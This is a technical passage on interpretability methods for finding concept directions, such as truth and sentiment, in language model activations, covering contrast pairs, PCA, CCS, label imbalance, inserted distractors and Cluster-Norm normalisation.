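Templates suit concepts that depend on a word or two, but they are harder to write for concepts like deception or urgency. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses a dataset called Rosetta Concept Pairs, which covers 17 such concepts. Fourteen language models from five laboratories generated the texts. Each positive text expresses the concept, and each negative text comes from a pool of sentences with similar meaning that are supposed to lack it. A pair enters the dataset only if all the models agree on its labels. Since the negatives aren't edits of the positives, the pairs control topic only approximately and don't guarantee matching syntax.

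Sixteen of the concepts have 250 pairs each. The other, exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system), has 249 after a correction. About 72% of its pairs had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the errors were unrelated to content, the labelled mean difference would have been 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the correct one, so it would have pointed in the opposite direction and been less than half as long. PCA or k-means on the pooled texts would have been unaffected, since neither uses labels. Unanimous agreement among the models did not prevent the mistake, so either they agreed on wrong labels or the error was introduced afterwards.

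Unanimous agreement can remove a pair that one model labels differently from the rest, but it probably doesn't remove stylistic habits that the generators share. If all fourteen models wrote urgent messages in short sentences and calm ones in long sentences, they would still agree on which message was urgent, and sentence length would remain a confounder. Dropping one generator at a time wouldn't reveal this, because the other thirteen would have the same habit. Henry reports that the results survive that test, which shows only that no single generator was responsible for them. He acknowledges that the pairs could reflect how language models tend to express a contrast, and he specifies a test with human-written pairs but has not run it.

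Human ratings suggest that one such habit was writing the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out. Thirty-one people rated 180 of the pairs, and 119 of these (66%) passed. The worst concept was moral valence (how morally good or bad something is), for which none of the ten rated pairs passed. The negatives were supposed to be morally neutral but described bad acts, which also have moral valence. Causation and deception had a milder version of the problem, and the agreement filter let these pairs through.

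Contrasting a concept with its opposite can differ from contrasting it with its absence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 16 models, the directions for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites. Swapping a true statement for a false one may therefore change two representations, weakening one and strengthening the other.

### Checking pairs before using them

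Automatic checks would not have caught the moral valence problem. A companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), points out that a classifier separates pairs of opposites perfectly, so high accuracy does not show that the negatives lack the concept. A stable result does not show this either, because the direction for the wrong contrast can be estimated just as precisely as the right one. When Henry split each concept's pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 in seven models, so about 125 pairs are enough to estimate a direction precisely in those models.

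Schouten and Bloem's method can detect a different fault, a second property that changes along with the target. For every direction, it compares how far apart the two texts in each pair lie with how much all the texts vary. It then ranks the directions by an eigenvalue, which is large when paired texts differ strongly along that direction. If the pairs isolate one property, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest.

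For COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, such as guests being gracious, or unpleasant, such as guests going hungry. The second identified the correct answer with 70% accuracy. An analyst who took only the first direction would have mistaken sentiment for truth. Counting the eigenvalues that stand out needs no target labels, but it would probably not flag the moral valence pairs, because good and bad can form a single clean axis, so people still need to read a sample of the pairs.

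### Can a concept change alone?

The main objection to minimal pairs is that they don't exist for some concepts. Changing whether a statement is true usually changes how plausible it is, and changing a review from positive to negative changes its vocabulary and often its tone. Schouten and Bloem say that isolating a concept perfectly is impossible in practice. If so, the direction an analyst finds will always mix the concept with other properties that change alongside it.

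In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome. It wrote each version once in each of four tones and once for each of four audiences, which gave 3,536 texts. Each pair consisted of the good and bad versions of one event, written in the same tone or for the same audience. A human annotator who checked 80 items blind found that all of them preserved the event and the sentiment.

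Du and colleagues averaged the activation differences between paired positive and negative texts to get a shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, this direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical pair's difference. Some of the rest depended systematically on tone and audience. Tone was the same within each pair, so any effect of tone that was added to the effect of sentiment would have cancelled. The part that depended on tone is therefore an interaction, meaning that the change from negative to positive differs between formal and casual writing. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remainder this interaction explains, because much of the remainder could come from wording specific to each event.

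The best reply is that other things can change along with the concept, as long as these side effects differ from pair to pair and don't consistently favour one side. Averaging then cancels them, and the same data support that claim. When Du and colleagues averaged the differences over held-out events, the averages for tone and for audience had median cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with the shared direction.

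Including both affirmative and negated statements in a dataset also largely separates truth from plausibility. In the city statements, the correlation between truth and text probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. If the side effect is large, PCA will still show it, but as a separate component that the analyst can recognise, as happened with g and q. Marks and Tegmark also used non-factual texts ending in either a likely or an unlikely token as a control. A direction that separates the likely endings from the unlikely ones well is probably tracking plausibility.

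This reply fails when the side effect can't be varied independently, as with politeness and words like "please", although such a side effect may be part of the concept. It also fails when the model has no single direction for the concept across contexts. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment on whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, using simple sentences from a controlled grammar. It found a representation of whether the two sentences matched in polarity (both affirmative or both negated), but this representation was not reliably interchangeable between pairs that described the same event and pairs that described different events. Averaging over contexts would still give a direction in such a case, but the model may not use it the same way in each context.

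## Subtracting paired activations

Differencing means subtracting one text's activation from the other's within each pair, which removes whatever the two texts share. In the numerical model, a true text and a false text with the same topic and format have the activations

h₁ = m + 3a t + 2b f + v + noise

h₂ = m + 3a t + 2b f − v + noise

The first three terms cancel, so h₁ − h₂ = 2v + noise. The noise in the two texts is independent, so the variances add to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in every direction. Subtracting helps even apart from removing topic and format, because the v term doubles while the noise's standard deviation grows only by a factor of about 1.4.

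### What happens when the partners don't match

Now suppose the analyst subtracts a randomly chosen false text from each true one. The difference is

2v + 3(a₁ − a₂) t + 2(b₁ − b₂) f + noise

The two texts have the same topic half the time, in which case a₁ − a₂ is 0. Otherwise it is +2 or −2, so its variance is 2. The variance of the differences is therefore 9 × 2 + 0.5 = 18.5 along t and 4 × 2 + 0.5 = 8.5 along f. The expected difference is still 2v, because the topic and format terms are positive as often as they are negative.

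An analyst who only wants the mean difference can therefore use random partners, but needs more pairs. With n pairs, the mean's sampling variance along t is 18.5/n for random partners and 0.5/n for matched ones, so random pairing takes 37 times as many pairs to reach the same precision in that direction. With random partners, PCA on the differences returns topic however many pairs there are.

The mean difference equals the mean of the true texts minus the mean of the false ones, however the texts are paired, so shuffling the partners in a set of minimal pairs wouldn't change it. The mean difference is precise because the true and false texts have the same mix of topics. Shuffling would ruin PCA, though, because the variance along t would return to about 18.5. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) accordingly requires pairs for PCA but not for the difference in means.

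Random pairing also doesn't remove the effect of a confounder. In the earlier example where truth correlates with topic, the mean difference still approaches 2v + 3.6t as the number of random pairs grows, whereas matched pairs give 2v.

An analyst without truth labels might pair texts at random. Half the pairs then contain two true texts or two false ones, and their differences add nothing along v. Every variance is double its value in the raw data (18.5, 8.5 and 2.5), so PCA returns the same components in the same order as it would without subtraction.

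| How the analyst subtracts | Mean difference | Variance along t | Variance along f | Variance along v | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, always true minus false | 2v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Arbitrary |
| Matched pairs, random order | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Target concept |
| Random partners, always true minus false | 2v | 18.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | Topic |
| Any two texts at random | 0 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | Topic |

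*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a widely used procedure that pairs consecutive texts in a list without using labels, subtracts their activations, rescales the differences and takes their first principal component. It generally uses between 5 and 128 pairs. The subtraction cancels topic and format if the analyst wrote and ordered the list so that neighbouring texts match in both, but it removes neither if the list is in random order.

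### The centring trap

In the first row of the table, PCA finds nothing even though the pairs are perfect, because PCA begins by subtracting the mean. If every difference is true minus false, that mean is 2v, the target concept. Centring removes it and leaves only noise, with the same variance in every direction.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the limiting case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but the first principal component is undefined because the differences have no variance. PCA therefore finds less of a concept's effect as that effect becomes more consistent across pairs.

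A simple remedy is to choose at random, for each pair, which text to subtract from the other. The differences are then 2v or −2v plus noise, their mean is close to zero, and the variance along v is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. K-means with two clusters would also work, since the differences form one group around 2v and another around −2v. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* uses this remedy, multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random before running PCA.

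*EasySteer* (2025), which describes software for controlling language models through their activations, includes an alternative called "Center PCA". It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves v plus noise for one text and −v plus noise for the other. The variance is 1.125 along v and 0.125 elsewhere, the same ninefold ratio as 4.5 to 0.5. Center PCA works slightly better than flipping the signs of differences at random when there are few pairs. Random signs rarely balance exactly, so centring still removes about 1/n of the concept's variance on average, whereas the two members of a pair always balance around their midpoint. The software also offers PCA on differences taken in a fixed order, but this removes v if the PCA routine centres its input, as standard routines do.

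None of these remedies determines which end of the direction means "true", because PCA can return either v or −v. *EasySteer* settles this by checking whether the positive or the negative texts lie further along the direction, which requires knowing which texts are positive.

*Two bugs in repeng*, a developer's report on a public library for computing such directions, describes a case of this problem. Every pair had the same positive prompt, "Tell me about oceans", and a different baseline word in the negative prompt. Subtracting a varying vector from a constant one leaves the varying vector's variance unchanged, so centring the differences removed the concept and left only the variation among the baseline words. At every layer, the direction from PCA on the differences had a cosine similarity of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the first component of the negative prompts alone. Splitting the data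 in half and comparing the direction from each half takes little compute and can reveal the problem. In the developer's test, the two PCA directions had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference.

The trap may also explain part of the large gap Im and Li measured between the mean difference and PCA on the differences. They computed directions for seven behaviours, such as refusal, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They then steered the model by adding each direction to its activations, and counted how often it chose the answer that showed the behaviour. The mean difference did better for every behaviour, with accuracies of 62% to 90%, compared with 32% to 68% for PCA on the differences. PCA on the differences did hardly better than PCA on the raw activations.

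Im and Li's formula takes every difference as positive minus negative. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters. If the answer showing the behaviour was A in some questions and B in others, the effect of the letter would have changed sign from pair to pair and survived centring, while the effect of the behaviour would have kept the same sign and been removed. The result is therefore good evidence against PCA on differences taken in a fixed order, but weak evidence against PCA on differences taken in a random order.

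Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the single vector that moves negative activations to their positive partners with the smallest average squared error. An analyst who knows which text in each pair is true should therefore use the mean, since PCA on the differences is most useful when the analyst doesn't know.

### Contrast pairs

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) aimed to find a model's representation of truth without labeled answers. It therefore used contrast pairs, ending each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with "Yes" and once with "No".

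The two texts share a topic and a format, so those cancel on subtraction, but they also end in different words. To include this in the numerical model, let w be the direction that represents the answer word and c the size of its effect. Let s be +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The activations are then

h⁺ = m + 3a t + 2b f + c w + s v + noise

h⁻ = m + 3a t + 2b f − c w − s v + noise

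and their difference is 2c w + 2s v + noise. The answer word contributes the same amount to every difference, while the contribution of truth changes sign depending on the right answer. Centring removes whatever is the same in every difference. In the trap that was the target concept, but here it is the nuisance. If half the right answers are "Yes", centring leaves a variance of 4.5 along v and 0.5 along w.

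Randomising the order of subtraction would be a mistake here because the answer word's contribution to the difference would change sign from pair to pair, giving it a variance of 4c² + 0.5. If c were 5, the variance would be 100.5, and PCA would return the answer-word direction.

Burns and colleagues do the centring before subtracting. They subtract the mean of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "Yes" text, and the mean of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, from each "No" text. For differences this is the same operation, because

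(h⁺ − μ⁺) − (h⁻ − μ⁻) = (h⁺ − h⁻) − (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

and μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the mean difference. PCA on the differences would have removed the answer word anyway. But separate normalisation matters for methods that look at each text on its own, since otherwise the "Yes" and "No" texts form two clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale each half by its average length, a step they describe as less essential.

The last step is to run PCA on the normalised differences and split the questions by the sign of their position along the first component. In the model, one group contains the questions whose right answer is "Yes" and the other contains those whose right answer is "No".

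### How much the consistency loss adds

PCA was only a comparison in that work. The main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, which is a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the text is true. Call the probabilities for the two texts p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, is low only when at least one of the two texts gets a probability close to zero. The final prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

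Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), split equally between the possible answers, and used 60% of them to fit the method. None of the unsupervised methods identifies which group means "Yes", so the researchers scored both possibilities on each test set and kept the higher score. With 400 test questions, random guessing would score about 52% on this measure. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets.

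CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 70.1% for PCA on the differences. Another simple method, which looks for a direction that separates the differences into two groups, averaged 70.2%. In an earlier version of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, these two simple methods had accuracies of 69.2% and 69.8%, at most two points below CCS. Most of the performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs, and the consistency loss adds little on average.

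These ratios somewhat overstate how close PCA came to CCS, because random guessing would reach 70% of the accuracy of CCS. Counting only points above 50%, PCA achieved about 95% of the CCS gain in the later version and 91% in the earlier one. Results also differed between models in ways the average doesn't show. PCA was more accurate than CCS on RoBERTa (65.7% versus 62.1%), but much less accurate on the excluded T0 (65.3% versus 77.6%). Both methods were well below a classifier trained with labels, which reached 83.7%.

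The pairs were still more useful than simply asking the model. The model's own answers, adjusted so that it gave each answer equally often, had an average accuracy of 67.2%. Putting absurdly wrong answers in front of the questions lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% in UnifiedQA, the model most affected. The accuracy of PCA fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%, and that of CCS improved slightly. Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect on the model's outputs, so this shows robustness to distracting text more than to deception.

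The algebra helps explain why two such different methods agree. Along any direction,

Var(h⁺ − h⁻) = Var(h⁺) + Var(h⁻) − 2 Cov(h⁺, h⁻)

Schouten and Bloem use this decomposition, which they credit to Belrose and colleagues, to relate PCA on differences to their own method. The first two terms are large when activations lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last is large when the two texts in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. In the numerical model, topic has high variance, but its positive covariance nearly cancels it, so topic contributes only 9.25 + 9.25 − 18 = 0.5. Truth has negative covariance, which adds to its variance, so it contributes 1.25 + 1.25 + 2 = 4.5.

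CCS also resembles PCA in that its confidence loss favours directions with high variance, because a probe can only give confident answers along a direction where activations are spread out. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on activations from Llama-2-7B with one loss at a time, using five datasets where the full method worked well. Average accuracy on each dataset was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. On film reviews, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

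But how closely CCS and PCA match depends on which token the analyst reads. Schouten and Bloem found that the two usually agreed at the answer word itself. At the full stop after it, PCA dropped almost to chance on three datasets where CCS still worked.

| Dataset, read at the full stop | CCS (median of 30 runs) | First component of the differences | Most accurate of the first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
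| Locations of cities | 98% | 51% | Second, 97% |
| Amazon product reviews | 93% | 53% | Second, 92% |
| Comparisons of two numbers | 92% | 56% | Fourth, 94% |

The differences still contained truth, but something else varied more, and an analyst without labels couldn't have known to look for truth in the fourth component. The consistency loss therefore matters more than the average in the original experiments suggests, at least when the target isn't the largest difference between the paired texts. Schouten and Bloem's method, which scores each direction relative to its overall variance, also recovered truth on all three datasets, with 93% to 99% accuracy.

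### When most of the right answers are the same

Burns and colleagues balanced the right answers in every dataset, which requires knowing them. Every contrast pair contains one true and one false text, so the texts are always balanced, but the questions need not be. Suppose that "Yes" is the right answer to a share p of them. The average of s is then 2p − 1, and its variance is

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

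This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.36 when p is 0.9. Centring removes the average of s along with the answer word, so only 36% of the concept's variance remains when 90% of answers are "Yes". When p is 1, every difference is 2c w + 2v plus noise. Truth is as constant as the answer word, so centring removes both. This is the centring trap again. Randomising the order can't help, because it would bring back the answer word together with truth.

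In the numerical model, partial imbalance doesn't change which direction PCA finds, given enough data, because everything else in the differences has a variance of only 0.5. Real differences also vary in other properties. If one of these had a variance of 2, it would rank behind truth in a balanced dataset, where truth has a variance of 4.5, but slightly ahead when p is 0.9, where truth has a variance of 1.94.

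Imbalance also moves the boundary between the groups. After centring, questions whose right answer is "Yes" lie at 4(1 − p) along v, and the others at −4p. When p is 0.9, these positions are 0.4 and −3.6. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it pushes more than a quarter of the "Yes" questions below zero and into the wrong group. The table assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the analyst has found v exactly.

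| Share of right answers that are "Yes" | Concept variance remaining | Total variance along v | Accuracy when splitting at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 4.50 | 99.8% |
| 80% | 64% | 3.06 | 90% |
| 90% | 36% | 1.94 | 74% |
| 99% | 4% | 0.66 | 53% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | Undefined |

At 90%, always answering "Yes" would beat this classifier. But the two groups are still four units apart, so a boundary at −1.6 would separate them almost perfectly. An analyst should plot the positions and look for a gap instead of assuming it lies at zero, or score the direction by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the boundary.

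An attempt to replicate the original results revealed the problem. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, illustrates it with three contrast pairs, one of which has "Yes" as the right answer. Normalisation flips one pair, placing its false text further towards truth than its true text. Accuracy is then 66.7% even if the method finds the right direction.

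The researchers took some of the original models and datasets and discarded questions with one of the two answers until they reached a chosen imbalance. On IMDB film reviews, CCS's accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. The researchers describe some datasets as surprisingly robust. A misplaced boundary wouldn't lower AUROC, so imbalance must also have made the direction itself worse.

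CCS and PCA may respond differently to imbalance, so these results test the formula for PCA only indirectly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a test of both methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with worked solutions. When all the training solutions were correct, both methods did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both did at least as well as with a balanced set. The formula gives the same result for p = 0 and p = 1, so it can't explain this difference.

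One possible explanation is that the variance depends on how the model represents a solution, regardless of its label. If the model represents some wrong solutions as correct, or some as more clearly wrong than others, the contribution of truth still varies among them and remains after centring. The model might represent all correct solutions alike, which would leave no such variation. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but the result means that label counts alone are not enough to predict how much damage imbalance will do.

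Imbalance is hard to avoid in some of the most important applications. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be "No". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes a similar test on safe and malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods trained on this set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A method that learned from labels on a separate set of easy examples reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, because the imbalance didn't affect its training data.

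The Alignment Forum post concludes that balancing a dataset requires the true labels, so the method isn't fully unsupervised. An analyst might get round this by adding a reversed version of every question, such as "Is it false that cats are mammals?" Exactly half of the right answers would then be "Yes", whatever the original answers were. This would only work if the model handles the reversal correctly. And if nearly all the original answers were "Yes", nearly all the answers to the reversed questions would be "No", so anything in the differences that depends on the reversal could be mistaken for truth.

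## Nuisance that survives subtraction, and normalising within clusters

Subtraction within contrast pairs removes topic and format only if they affect both texts in a pair equally. This holds in the numerical model used so far, because its activation is a sum of separate effects. In a real language model, a word that appears in both texts can affect the two activations differently, so their difference still contains information about that word.

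### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this can badly mislead an unsupervised method. They made contrast pairs from IMDb film reviews by ending one text with the claim that the review was positive and the other with the claim that it was negative. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. After normalising the positive and negative texts separately, they applied PCA, k-means and CCS to last-token activations from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

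All three methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means instead separated the reviews containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". CCS's results depended on its random starting point, but many of the 50 runs sorted the reviews by the inserted word with 100% accuracy.

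Real datasets are unlikely to contain such an odd pattern, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried inserting an opinion. They introduced Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review they added a statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

The inserted property wasn't always the most prominent feature. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify which of two topics a passage is about, the first principal component of Chinchilla's activations still corresponded to the right answer and the second to the random word, so PCA and k-means still worked. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words. A single mention of Alice's opinion also had too little effect on it, so the researchers used five mentions to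 get a similar result.

In a third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice disliked capitalism and answered wrongly whenever a passage was about a company, but it never stated her opinion about the passage in question. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers for companies, while PCA and k-means mostly still found the right ones.

### Why the consistency loss doesn't help

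CCS should have an advantage over PCA because its consistency loss requires the probabilities for a statement and its opposite to add up to one. But Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this condition. Let h be such a property, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. Suppose a probe gives the first text in each pair the probability h and the second text 1 − h. The two losses are then

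[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The probe's final prediction, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h. If h is 1 for reviews followed by "Banana", the probe has a perfect loss and detects only "Banana".

A second theorem shows that we can change any probe's answers to whatever we like without changing its consistency loss. For each answer we want to change, we replace each of the two probabilities p with 1 − p, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum goes from 1.1 to 0.9, and the consistency loss depends only on how far the sum is from one. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as the version that Farquhar and colleagues used does.

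These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A CCS probe is also linear, so it measures every text's position along the same direction. It can detect "Banana" in this way only if the activations contain a direction along which "Banana" raises the first text and lowers the second.

### A word represented jointly with the answer

Such a direction exists if the model represents the inserted word jointly with the answer. This is an interaction. To add it to the numerical model, let r be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Let u be the direction for the word itself, k the size of its effect, and j the direction for the joint effect, which has size 1.5. The other terms are as before, with "positive" in place of "Yes". The two activations are

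h⁺ = m + 3a t + 2b f + k r u + c w + s v + 1.5 r j + noise

h⁻ = m + 3a t + 2b f + k r u − c w − s v − 1.5 r j + noise

and their difference is

h⁺ − h⁻ = 2c w + 2s v + 3r j + noise

The word's own effect, k r u, cancels however large it is. The joint effect doubles because it has opposite signs in the two texts. Centring over the whole dataset removes 2c w, as before, but leaves 3r j, which averages zero because r is +1 as often as −1.

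The inserted word therefore contributes a variance of 9 to the differences and truth contributes 4. With noise the totals are 9.5 and 4.5, so PCA returns j. K-means also splits the pairs by the inserted word. Since r is independent of s, that split is 50% accurate on sentiment, as Farquhar and colleagues observed. The word comes first whenever its joint effect is larger than the effect of truth, which has size 1 here.

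| Effect | In h⁺ | In h⁻ | Left after subtraction and global centring | Left if "Banana" and "Shed" pairs are centred separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | k r u | k r u | Nothing | Nothing |
| Answer word | c w | −c w | Nothing | Nothing |
| Inserted word jointly with answer | 1.5 r j | −1.5 r j | 3r j | Nothing |
| Truth | s v | −s v | 2s v | 2s v |

Like the joint effect, truth in this table is an interaction with the answer, because whether "the review is positive" is true depends on both the review and the answer word. Removing every interaction with the answer would therefore remove truth as well.

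The interaction also explains Alice's effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than tracking the opinion itself. That match is a joint property of the two words, and it sorts the reviews exactly as her opinion does.

It is less obvious why a model would represent "Banana" jointly with an answer. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks found that linear classifiers could recover the XOR of two properties (whether exactly one is present) from LLaMA-2-13B, even when combining them seemed to have no use. A reader who tried to replicate this with another model and Amazon reviews got over 90% accuracy on each property but at most 75% on the XOR. A classifier can reach 75% by detecting only whether at least one property is present, so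 this tentative replication is not evidence of a separate direction for the XOR.

Another reader suggested that models compute each property slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because both rely on some of the same internal components. Joint effects would then be common but usually small. The effect may have been unusually large for "Banana" and "Shed" because they came last, so the researchers were reading the activations of those words themselves.

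Dividing the two halves by different standard deviations can also leave nuisance in the differences, because shared effects no longer cancel exactly. A 10% mismatch leaves about a tenth of the topic effect. Dividing both halves by the same number avoids this.

### How Cluster-Norm works

An analyst who knows which word each pair contains can centre the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs separately. Among the "Banana" pairs r is always +1, so the joint effect adds 3j to every difference and centring removes it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a way to do this without knowing the words, by inferring the groups from the activations:

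1. Average the two activations in each pair. In the numerical model this gives m + 3a t + 2b f + k r u plus noise. The answer word, truth and the joint effect all cancel because they have opposite signs in the two texts.
2. Cluster the averages. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and chooses the number of clusters itself. They required at least five pairs per cluster.
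3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the first texts from each first text and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the second texts.
4. Subtract the second text's activation from the first's in each pair, and run PCA or CCS as usual.

If k is larger than 3, the inserted word is the largest source of variance in the averages, and the clusters should separate "Banana" from "Shed". Step 3 then removes the joint effect. Apart from the rescaling, the differences are 2s v plus noise, so PCA recovers the truth direction.

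The size of the joint effect, 1.5 here, determines how much harm the word does, while k determines whether the clusters follow the word. If k were only 1, the clusters might follow topic and format instead. Each cluster would then contain both words, and centring within clusters would leave the joint effect in place.

### What the experiments found

Laurito and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on six smaller models. Their main results come from Mistral-7B, with 70% of the data used for training and 30% for testing. In the table, "global" means they normalised over the whole training set, and the last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained with labels.

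| Experiment | PCA, global | PCA, Cluster-Norm | CCS, global | CCS, Cluster-Norm | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| True and false claims, plain prompt | 66% | 66% | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| True and false claims, "professor" prompt | 79% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The random-word result is good evidence that the method can work. Laurito and colleagues normalised the test pairs globally rather than within clusters, so any joint effect was still present in the test data, and the higher accuracy must come from a better direction. The other five models usually improved too.

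The gain with Alice's opinion is harder to interpret. CCS improved by 21 percentage points, but PCA hardly changed. Few of the CCS runs on Mistral-7B had followed Alice's opinion even with global normalisation, so removing the opinion's influence may not explain the gain. Cluster-Norm also tended to help in the other models, except Phi-2, where it did worse than global normalisation.

In the experiment on claims, the "professor" prompt instructed the model to interpret each claim literally and avoid common myths. This raised the accuracy of PCA by 13 points with or without Cluster-Norm. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect in Chinchilla. The instructions are the same for every claim, so they add no variance that preprocessing could remove, yet they change how prominently the model represents the right answer. Two analysts can therefore get different results from the same claims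 by wording their instructions differently. Laurito and colleagues add that Cluster-Norm does not separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a simulated character.

Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the experiment in which the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. With global normalisation, PCA on Mistral-7B was 100% accurate on questions about companies, and no CCS run followed her wrong answers. They suspect that model size explains the difference, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters. However, the accuracy of Mistral-7B's own answers to company questions fell from 96% to 39% when the examples showed Alice avoiding the word "company". A distractor can evidently change a model's output without becoming the largest difference between paired activations.

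### Can clustering the averages remove the target?

Laurito and colleagues describe the clustering step as effectively blind to truth, because truth cancels when they average each pair. They acknowledge that this assumes the averages contain no information about truth. The numerical model makes the same assumption by leaving out the content of the review.

A review's sentiment appears in both texts and also determines which answer is true. Let z be the direction for sentiment and e the size of its effect. Each activation then contains an extra term e s z, where s is the same variable that multiplies v. This term cancels in the difference but remains in the average. If e is large enough, the clusters will separate positive reviews from negative ones.

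Centring within those clusters would delete the target, because all the right answers in each cluster would be the same. The preprocessing would have created this imbalance in a balanced dataset. If the clusters were only 90% pure, 36% of the variance due to truth would remain, as in a dataset where 90% of the right answers are "Yes".

The problem could arise for other questions. If a model has worked out that cats are mammals before it reaches "Yes" or "No", both activations may contain that conclusion. A model that works out more answers correctly in advance might therefore be more affected. Small clusters are also risky because five reviews drawn at random from a balanced dataset all have the same sentiment one time in sixteen.

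This argument follows from the algebra, not from an observed failure. Laurito and colleagues do not report how closely their clusters matched sentiment, but some of their results suggest the match was poor. Averaged over the six models, Cluster-Norm tended to do better than global normalisation even on reviews with no opinion inserted. If the clusters had matched sentiment closely, its accuracy should have fallen towards chance.

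An analyst can check for the problem by asking the model each question directly and counting its answers in each cluster. A cluster with nearly all "positive" answers has probably captured the target. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* suggests using such rough labels to rebalance a training set. These labels are less reliable when a distractor has influenced the model's answers, as Alice did in Mistral-7B.

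### Later tests with more realistic distractors

The same 2026 paper tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including PCA, CCS and direct prompting. Each prompt contained a GSM8K maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. The researchers gave one solution, chosen at random, a distracting property. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

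The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and a change of tense left most within 2. This fits the numerical model, in which a distractor does serious harm only if its joint effect with the answer is comparable to the effect of truth.

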